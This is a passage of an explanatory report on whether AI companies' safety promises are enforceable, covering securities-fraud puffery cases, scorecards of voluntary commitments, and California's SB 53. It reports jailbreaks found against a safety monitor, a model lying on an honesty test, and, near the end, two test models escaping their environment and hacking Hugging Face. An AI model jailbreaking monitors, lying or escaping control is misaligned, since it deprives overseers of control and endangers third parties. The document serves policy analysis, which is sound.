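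No judge or jury decided whether the Security Statement was false, and none will in this case. Engelmayer decided only that it could be fraudulent if the SEC proved its allegations. His ruling still stands because the parties did not ask him to withdraw it, so lawyers can cite it. But other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision and will do so only if they find its reasoning persuasive.

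There is some reason to think they might. In 2022 a federal judge in Texas let SolarWinds' shareholders sue over the same web page, and the company settled with them for $26 million. Engelmayer also applied a distinction that appeals courts had already drawn, and appeals courts' decisions bind the trial courts below them.

### Codes of ethics on appeal

In 2010 Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after the board found that he had falsified expense reports and lied about his relationship with a contractor. Hurd had publicly promoted the company's code of conduct while breaking it. Shareholders, who put their losses at $10 billion, argued that the code and his praise of it had deceived them. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim. The court called such statements "inherently aspirational", according to *Retail Wholesale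 & Dep't Store Union Local 338 Ret. Fund v. Hewlett-Packard* on the legal blog The Race to the Bottom. It reasoned that nobody could verify them objectively and that Hewlett-Packard did not imply everyone would obey the code by publishing it.

There was also a practical reason. American rules all but require listed companies to have a code of ethics. If every breach made the code a false statement, a company would commit securities fraud whenever an executive misbehaved.

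The judges thought the case might have been closer if Hurd's misconduct had resembled Hewlett-Packard's 2006 scandal, in which the company's investigators obtained directors' and journalists' phone records by deception. Readers could then have taken the code as a specific promise not to do the same thing again. The code's wording would have been the same, so its meaning depended partly on what had recently gone wrong.

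The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, ruled similarly two years later in a case against the health insurer Cigna. Cigna had bought a Medicare insurer and then received more than 75 government notices for breaking Medicare rules. In January 2016 the government barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers, and its shares fell about 3% in four days. Cigna had told investors in its annual report for 2013 that it had "established policies and procedures" for complying with the rules. It dropped that phrase from the next year's report, but in both reports it said it expected to keep devoting "significant resources" to compliance. Judge Cabranes (2019), in *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, called the company's code of ethics a "textbook example" of puffery and found its compliance statements too tentative and generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

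For contrast, Cabranes cited an earlier case about JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar had told investors that it had installed equipment to treat its waste and kept environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. Shareholders alleged that the factory was polluting anyway, and the Second Circuit let their suit proceed. A company can therefore mislead investors about a control that exists if it describes the control in confident detail and omits that it isn't working, because investors will infer from the description that it works.

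A code of conduct is not automatically safe either, because courts look at the individual statement, whatever document it appears in. Later in 2019 the jeweller Signet argued that the Cigna decision protected everything in its code, including its policies on sexual harassment and promotion by merit. A New York judge disagreed. Simpson Thacher's *Southern District of New York Second Circuit's Decision in Singh v. Cigna* (2019) reports that she held the decision had not exempted "an entire category of statements".

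### The argument behind the line

None of these judges sets out a single formula, but their reasoning fits together as an argument with four premises:

1. **Specificity.** A statement can be false only if it rules something out. "Least privilege" rules out giving administrator rights to people who don't need them. "Act with integrity" rules out very little that people would agree on.
2. **Present tense.** A fraudulent statement has to be false or misleading when the company makes it. A description of current practice can be. A promise usually can't, unless the company never meant to keep it or already knew that it couldn't.
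3. **Verifiability.** Somebody must be able to compare the statement with facts, such as a list of who holds administrator rights.
4. **Reliance.** A reasonable investor would give the statement some weight in deciding whether to buy or sell shares.

A statement that meets all four conditions is a statement of fact. A company commits fraud if it makes such a statement when it is false and either knows this or recklessly ignores the possibility.

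Specific claims can usually be checked, but some claims by AI vendors can't be checked reliably. "Our model has no hidden goals" is a fairly specific claim about the present, yet researchers have no dependable way to test it. A court might treat it as the company's opinion, but it could still mislead if the company's own tests had found evidence of hidden goals.

The most doubtful premise is that investors don't rely on such statements. Judges generally decide what a reasonable investor would ignore without asking any investors, and companies presumably publish codes of ethics to impress someone. The falls in share price don't show whether investors relied on the codes, since Cigna's shares would probably have dropped on news of the sanctions even if no one had read its code. The judges' stronger argument is that a reader who did rely on "we act with integrity" could not say what he had relied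 on the company to do.

### Three sentences from an AI vendor

Suppose an AI company publishes three sentences: "Safety is our priority", "We red-team every model before release" and "Access to model weights requires two-person approval".

"Safety is our priority" is almost certainly puffery. Even an email showing that an executive chose an early launch over another month of testing would not clearly contradict it, because a company can put one priority ahead of another. The company would face more legal risk if it used the sentence to answer a specific question, such as whether it had finished testing a particular model, because investors might take the answer as a yes.

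"We red-team every model before release" is a statement of fact, and because of the word "every", one untested model would make it false. The vendor could argue that two employees trying to provoke a chatbot for an afternoon counts as red-teaming, that a small update is not a new "model", or that a preview for selected customers is not a "release". The narrowest readings are risky because a court would ask what a reasonable investor took the sentence to mean. Even if the statement were false, one missed test of a minor model might be too trivial to matter to investors.

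The sentence about weights most resembles the claims that survived in SolarWinds. Theft of the weights could cost an AI company much of its value, so investors have reason to care, and an engineer could test the claim by trying to copy the weights alone. But the word "requires" is ambiguous, because the company's written policy might require two people while any administrator can in practice get in alone. Most readers would probably take the sentence to mean that one person cannot get access. If staff knew that dozens of people could each do so, the vendor would be close to SolarWinds' alleged position. The case would be much weaker if one engineer had bypassed the rule in a single emergency.

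### Do companies gain by being vague?

If SolarWinds had published only its blog posts, no fraud claim would have survived. The company got into trouble for the one document in which it told customers something useful. Lawyers can conclude that vague statements are safer, and Dorsey's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal Securities Fraud* (2019) says of Cigna that the court had "effectively offered companies guidance" on how to word such statements. A vendor that has excellent controls and describes them in detail runs more legal risk than one that has no controls and publishes a slogan, which is perverse if the aim is to inform people.

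The usual reply is that the law penalises false detail, so a company can avoid liability by telling the truth. SolarWinds could have written that it was introducing a secure development lifecycle during 2018, which is what the email allegedly proposed to tell people who asked. The risk of liability also gives readers a reason to trust detail. If companies could describe imaginary controls without penalty, a precise description would be no more credible than a slogan, and vendors with real controls would have no way to stand out.

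The reply is right about the incentive to lie but overstates the incentive to speak. A truthful company may still have to defend itself against shareholders who sue after bad news, and a control that worked when the company described it may lapse before anyone updates the description. Whether vendors still publish details depends largely on their customers. Large organisations commonly send suppliers security questionnaires, and a supplier that answered a question about passwords with "security is our priority" would lose business. Members of the public who use a chatbot have no such leverage, so a vendor probably loses less business by being vague with them than with banks.

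### Investors and customers

All of these cases concern people who bought shares. A customer who bought only the software cannot use securities fraud law, even if hackers got in through it. For customers, the relevant law is usually consumer protection law, including the FTC's rule against deception. Puffery is a defence there too, but the two areas of law differ in many other ways.

Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, a plaintiff must show that a statement was false or misleading and that the company knew this or was reckless about it. Shareholders, unlike the SEC, must also prove that they relied on the statement and that it caused their losses. The FTC does not have to prove intent or, under its substantiation rule, that the claim was false. If the vendor with the two-person rule kept no record of approvals and had never tested the system, the FTC could object on that basis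 alone. A shareholder would need evidence that one person acting alone could reach the weights and that someone responsible knew this or ignored the signs.

The audience affects both how a claim is read and whether it is important. Judges assume that investors discount corporate self-praise, but a reasonable parent choosing a chatbot for a child may take "safe" literally, and the FTC would judge the claim by the parent's reading. A false claim about one small product might never affect the company's share price, yet be the only reason a hospital bought the product.

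## Scoring AI companies on their 2023 promises to the White House

Fraud law rarely applies to broken promises, so it has mostly been outside researchers who check whether AI companies keep their safety promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt. The researchers scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, using only what the companies had published about themselves.

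### Eight promises, 30 indicators

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House attached no penalties and set up no way to monitor progress.

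The three pages of promises set no thresholds for how much a company had to do. Wang and colleagues split the promises into 30 indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text, and scored every company 1 or 0 on each. A company got a 1 if its own documents showed that it had done what it had promised in that phrase.

The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, usage policies and blog posts. Then, for each of the 480 pairings of a company with an indicator, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity for anything they had missed and reviewed the pages it linked to. They stopped at 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. If an indicator was about a particular model, they used the company's flagship.

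Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairings, justifying each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. About half of the final scores are ones, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, and 75.6% is roughly halfway between that and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the promises, which seems right, because it is hard to agree on whether a company has done enough to "protect children".

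### From a promise about weights to a score

The third commitment, on securing model weights, shows how the scoring worked. It became three indicators.

| Indicator | What earned a 1 | Companies that earned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure environment | Security measures for the weights themselves, beyond general cloud security | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider threats | A programme to detect threats from staff, covering the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
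| Limited access | Only staff who need the weights for their jobs can reach them | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Anthropic earned the first point because it wrote in 2023 that it was implementing two-party controls, which require two people to act together, and other measures to protect its weights. It earned the second because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the framework described tools for managing access but did not specifically apply them to the weights, which left it with a score of 67%. Microsoft and OpenAI also scored 67%, but on a different pair of indicators.

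The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this commitment, with 11 of the 16 companies getting zero. Its detailed tables give an average of 23%, with ten companies getting zero. Palantir accounts for the whole difference. It got full marks by default in the tables because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models.

Some of the scoring decisions were close. Cohere said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure to authorised employees who needed it for their role, but got a 0 because infrastructure is not the same as weights. Google got a 1 for applying access controls so that only necessary personnel had access for business purposes. Another pair of scorers might well have given both companies the same score.

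### Who scored well

Across all 30 indicators, the mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership itself earned a company two points for sharing information, but two points out of 30 can explain at most 7 of the roughly 33 percentage points between the groups.

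The highest average for any commitment, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is mostly a result of the scoring method. Half of the companies had flagship models that produced no audio or images, and the researchers gave each of these companies all four points by default. Without those four indicators, IBM's overall score would fall from 53% to 46%.

Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single judgement separates OpenAI from Anthropic. OpenAI missed the point for reporting its model's limitations because its report described safety problems but didn't cover limitations comprehensively. Cohere earned that point by listing the languages its model supported. The order of companies with similar scores therefore means little. OpenAI's 21-indicator lead over Apple is far too large for such judgements to explain.

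### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria, so the control may still exist. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and even a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe its defences in detail, because that could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

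Some companies scored 0 in areas where they had done a good deal of work. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a 0 for internal red-teaming because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, as the promise required. Other zeros were for promises that hardly applied. Meta got a 0 for protecting model weights, but anyone could download its flagship, Llama 3.3, so there was no point in stealing them. The promise did still cover models that Meta had not yet released.

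Microsoft got a 0 for external red-teaming, the subject of the 2023 promise quoted at the start. It had reported building capacity for outside testing but did not make clear whether outside experts had red-teamed its models. Microsoft may have broken its promise, but it could argue that the promise did not cover Phi-4, the small model on which the researchers scored it. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4.

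### What a one means

A score of 1 means that a company document describes the practice, which can prove very little. SolarWinds' web page described "least privilege" access, and a similar sentence about model weights would have earned it a point here, regardless of what its staff were writing to one another. A 1 is usually evidence on only one of the five questions about a control, whether it exists, and that evidence is the vendor's word. Finding out whether the control operates requires records or inside access of the kind that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had at Anthropic.

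Some scores of one establish even less. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety standards because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though, as the paper notes, encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

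Still, a score of one is better evidence than a slogan, because a company takes a legal risk if it falsely describes a specific control. The most useful part of the study for customers is probably the appendix, which gives the reason for every score. Customers can ask the vendor about any zeros and about the documents that often accompany scores of one.

### Rating the plan instead

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, instead rated the quality of companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will assess and reduce severe risks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI used 65 criteria, such as whether a company has third parties test its models and whether it discloses how often it evaluates them. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100% if the measures were exemplary.

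Unlike a yes-or-no indicator, a graded scale can separate a thorough plan from a token one. But an excellent framework is mainly evidence of good design. A company could earn a high mark from SaferAI for procedures it has yet to carry out, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for documents showing that a company had done something.

SaferAI's ratings also changed quickly. In October 2024 Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's, but by July 2025 Meta had overtaken it. Meta may have become more careful, but its rating would also have risen if it had only written a better document. DeepMind objected that the ratings left out some of its safety work. A company that received many zeros from Wang and colleagues could make the same objection.

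SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that companies at first had not even written down their plans, and that many plans were still far from adequate. The Future of Life Institute, a California nonprofit, published its own assessment on the same day and also rated the major companies' risk management as poor or merely adequate. Both assessments describe the companies as of mid-2025. A California law, SB 53, has since required large developers to publish their frameworks, so having one no longer sets a company apart.

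### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a new set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Each company is to put "robust internal controls" on its models, have an internal team monitor them, bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes a line suggesting that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

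Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as both a "statement of principles" and a set of voluntary commitments, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The wording is closer to a statement of principles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* describes a pledge that uses the words "believe" and "should". Under that wording, a company that hasn't hired an auditor has not broken a promise, because it said only that it believes it should hire one.

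The position changed on 3 December, when the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the steps and their deadlines, all of which remain voluntary. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

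Wang and colleagues ended their study with three recommendations for promises of this kind, which make a reasonable test of the accord.

A commitment should be **precise**, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company had met it. The accord does this fairly well for organisational steps with December deadlines, since a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by the end of the year. It is much less precise about the controls themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a requirement to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, alignment being how far a model behaves as its developers intend. A company could satisfy that with one test a year or a thousand a day. The internal standards due in January might settle the matter, but each company is apparently free to set its own. The promise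 about the board committee is weaker still, since a company could keep it by aiming to hold a meeting, even if the meeting never happened.

**Targeted.** The 2023 commitments were much the same for every signatory, including companies that mostly did not develop models. All six signatories of the accord train large models, so its terms at least apply to them. This improvement comes more from who signed than from how the terms were written. Nvidia, for example, earns most of its money from chips but has the same duties as OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

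**Publicly verifiable.** Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report periodically on what they had done about each commitment, and praised a web page on which Anthropic matches its promises to its actions. The accord goes further than the 2023 text in one important respect, because an outsider checks whether controls work, which none of the scorecards could do. But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and of the five steps with deadlines, a company must announce only the roadmap. If the findings stay private, a future scorer will be able to give a company a 1 for having an auditor without knowing what the auditor found.

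The choice of auditor matters too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the AI companies are hiring their own auditors, and a lenient one would be easier to hire.

One argument for starting with voluntary promises is that they let companies try different approaches before anyone writes one into law, as Wang and colleagues accept. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. It would be a more convincing start with a date for results. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline on the list before anyone outside it had tested any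 of its controls.

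## Safety frameworks under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, makes one kind of safety promise enforceable. Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks the rules in its own safety framework has also broken state law. By contrast, a company that misses a deadline in the White House accord faces no penalty. Each company still writes its own rules under SB 53, so the early disputes have mostly been about what the companies had promised.

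### Threshold, safeguard, decision

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting a model's development.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could add meaningfully to the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

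Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff write a Safeguards Report that covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees the process.

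A framework's central promise is therefore that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company will have a specified control in place before releasing it. The company can break that promise by leaving out the control, or avoid the obligation by deciding that the model falls below the threshold.

OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

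### When the safeguards carry the weight

A company can argue that a model is safe because it can't do anything very dangerous, or because safeguards stop people from using its dangerous abilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes a shift from the first argument to the second. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began saying that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons.

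If a model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm, a broken filter matters little. Once the company says the model might be strong enough, its safety case depends on the filter and on the security that stops thieves from copying the weights and running the model without the filter. A false claim about either could hide a serious danger.

The blog found that some companies supported these claims much better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI described their filters and published decent evidence that they were robust, while DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its own. xAI said it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were.

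OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) provides better evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. A second AI model monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. On a deliberately difficult test, the monitor caught 77.8% of the risky requests and 88.8% of the risky answers. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the monitor, and found six. The British government's AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. It worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

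OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks are hard to find and that people who use them still risk being detected and losing their accounts. A reader can see roughly how strong the monitor is and what OpenAI was relying on when the monitor failed. The figures measure how well the monitor's design withstands attack, but they give little information about how often OpenAI catches the people who get through.

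### What the statute requires

The full text of the law is in AGORA's database of AI legislation, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

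These companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

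The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute doesn't set a threshold or require any particular safeguard. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material.

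When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarising the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, which the office keeps confidential.

No frontier developer, large or small, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks.

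SB 53 has two main exceptions. The ban on misleading statements does not cover a company's good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

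The good-faith exception applies only to statements. The statute lists a company's failure to follow its own framework as a separate violation, with no exception for honest mistakes. California can therefore act when a company breaks a promise it sincerely meant to keep, whereas in the SolarWinds case the SEC needed a statement that was false when the company made it.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. That is about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about 26 minutes for Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations when a company breaks the same rule for several models.

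Earlier drafts were stricter. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: a disputed rule

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group alleged that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

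The dispute turns on one entry in the Preparedness Framework, which has three parts.

| Part of the entry for High | What it covers | Mentions autonomy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | Automating attacks, or automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws | No |
| Associated risk | More and larger cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that gets around OpenAI's own controls | Yes |
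| Required safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use | No |

OpenAI replied that the safeguards against misalignment apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, it admitted its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that tests and expert judgement had shown no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

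OpenAI's reading has some support. Safeguards against misalignment would address only one risk in the entry, the one that depends on autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary from before the dispute, concludes only that a High rating "probably" triggers these safeguards. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the documents were unambiguous.

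Two other passages in the framework count against OpenAI. A separate table already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any area, so on OpenAI's reading the line in the cybersecurity entry would add almost nothing. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would be safe. That suggests weak autonomy belongs in the Safeguards Report as evidence for the advisory group to examine, and isn't a reason to do without the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for such a report, because it reviews the model's actions only after they happen.

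Whether the model had long-range autonomy is also uncertain. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test of the model's hacking skills, supports OpenAI's position. The model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and repeatedly lost track of what it was doing between stages. But American government testers, whose findings are in OpenAI's system card, saw it make progress on hard security tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and was relying on rough substitutes.

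OpenAI also handled two uncertainties in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. It also could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it accepted the absence of evidence as sufficient.

If the attorney general pursued the case, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, especially because the company disclosed the problem itself. The exception would not protect OpenAI if a court decided that the framework required the missing safeguards. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California has sued OpenAI in a separate case, which the next section covers.

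### xAI's honesty threshold: a broken rule

In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a standard honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. This account comes from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote on behalf of the Midas Project, the group making the accusation. She also reports xAI's reply that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

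xAI broke its rule unless the framework excluded coding models. An unwritten exception would be hard to justify because xAI adopted the rule to limit the risk of losing control of a model, and a coding model that acts on its own can arguably do more damage by lying than a chatbot can. However, the framework gives xAI some discretion. Its first page, which METR quotes, describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

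SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release could not have violated it. The same release in 2026 would have given the attorney general a much simpler case than GPT-5.3-Codex, because it would have required only comparing two numbers, with no dispute over the meaning of "in conjunction with".

A rule that is easy to check can still be a poor safeguard. The AI Lab Watch post calls xAI's plan for misaligned models "deeply confused", partly because a test of how often a model lies in set situations would miss one that schemes more subtly. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied in 49% of the test's cases. That met the rule's 50% limit, but the model is hardly safer than one that lies in 51% of cases and fails.

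### Anthropic's pause: a changed rule

In its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once promised that if a model reached a dangerous level of ability, it would pause until it had the matching safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026.

Explaining Anthropic's decision, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting otherwise could mean a ruinous delay. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

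Karnofsky's argument deserves more weight than Gallagher gives it. The company measures whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and the more severe the consequences of crossing it, the stronger the company's motive to find that the model hasn't. A softer rule may produce more honest measurements. But dropping the promise to pause also removes the protection it gave, and an outside evaluator could have reduced the pressure on the measurements while keeping the promise.

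The old promise was also less firm than it sounded. The AI Lab Watch post quotes a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The post points out that Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard shortly before the standard took effect for it, by excluding many insiders from the list of threats.

Anthropic did not have to justify version 3.0 of its policy under SB 53, because it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law just before it took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much less detailed, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. SB 53 therefore requires Anthropic to follow the vaguer framework while leaving it free to abandon the more detailed policy.

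SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, regardless of which document contains the promise. California could object if Anthropic claimed to follow a safeguard in its detailed voluntary policy while knowing that it did not, but not if Anthropic openly deleted the safeguard.

### Astra and the missing tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI split its rules in a similar way. It designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. The new framework has three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and it also covers harmful manipulation. Its section on safety mitigations commits OpenAI to "appropriate" measures, while the Preparedness Framework lists specific requirements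 for each threshold.

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and had instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the newer document showed how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

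That is a fair answer for cyberattacks, where a reader could work out the tier even though the label is missing. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the older framework, which defines Critical in nearly the same words that the newer framework uses for tier 3.

The answer does not work for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of this risk. But OpenAI says in the newer document that it currently estimates the risk's probability and severity. If it made that assessment for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary with the release. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have departed from its own framework.

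OpenAI's one possible defense is that it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". That might excuse a missing tier, but it would be a weaker excuse for publishing no assessment at all. The complaint's allegation of a broken rule looks strong on loss of control. On the other risks, the complaint is closer to a dispute over whether OpenAI must use its own labels.

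### Who writes the rules and who checks them

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published the fullest case for California's approach in November 2026. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi (2026) and a dozen co-writers led by Scott Singer, starts from a dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they find. Government bodies then verify the claims.

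Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, one of its advisers, have since joined AI companies. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Ball is now at OpenAI.

SB 53 does not require any official to inspect a company or test its safeguards. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both complaints against OpenAI fit that prediction, since a nonprofit made them after comparing public documents. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations, which matters because they can see what the documents leave out.

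An incident in July 2026 exposed another gap in SB 53, which was designed to gather evidence about AI risk. Two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state decided that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

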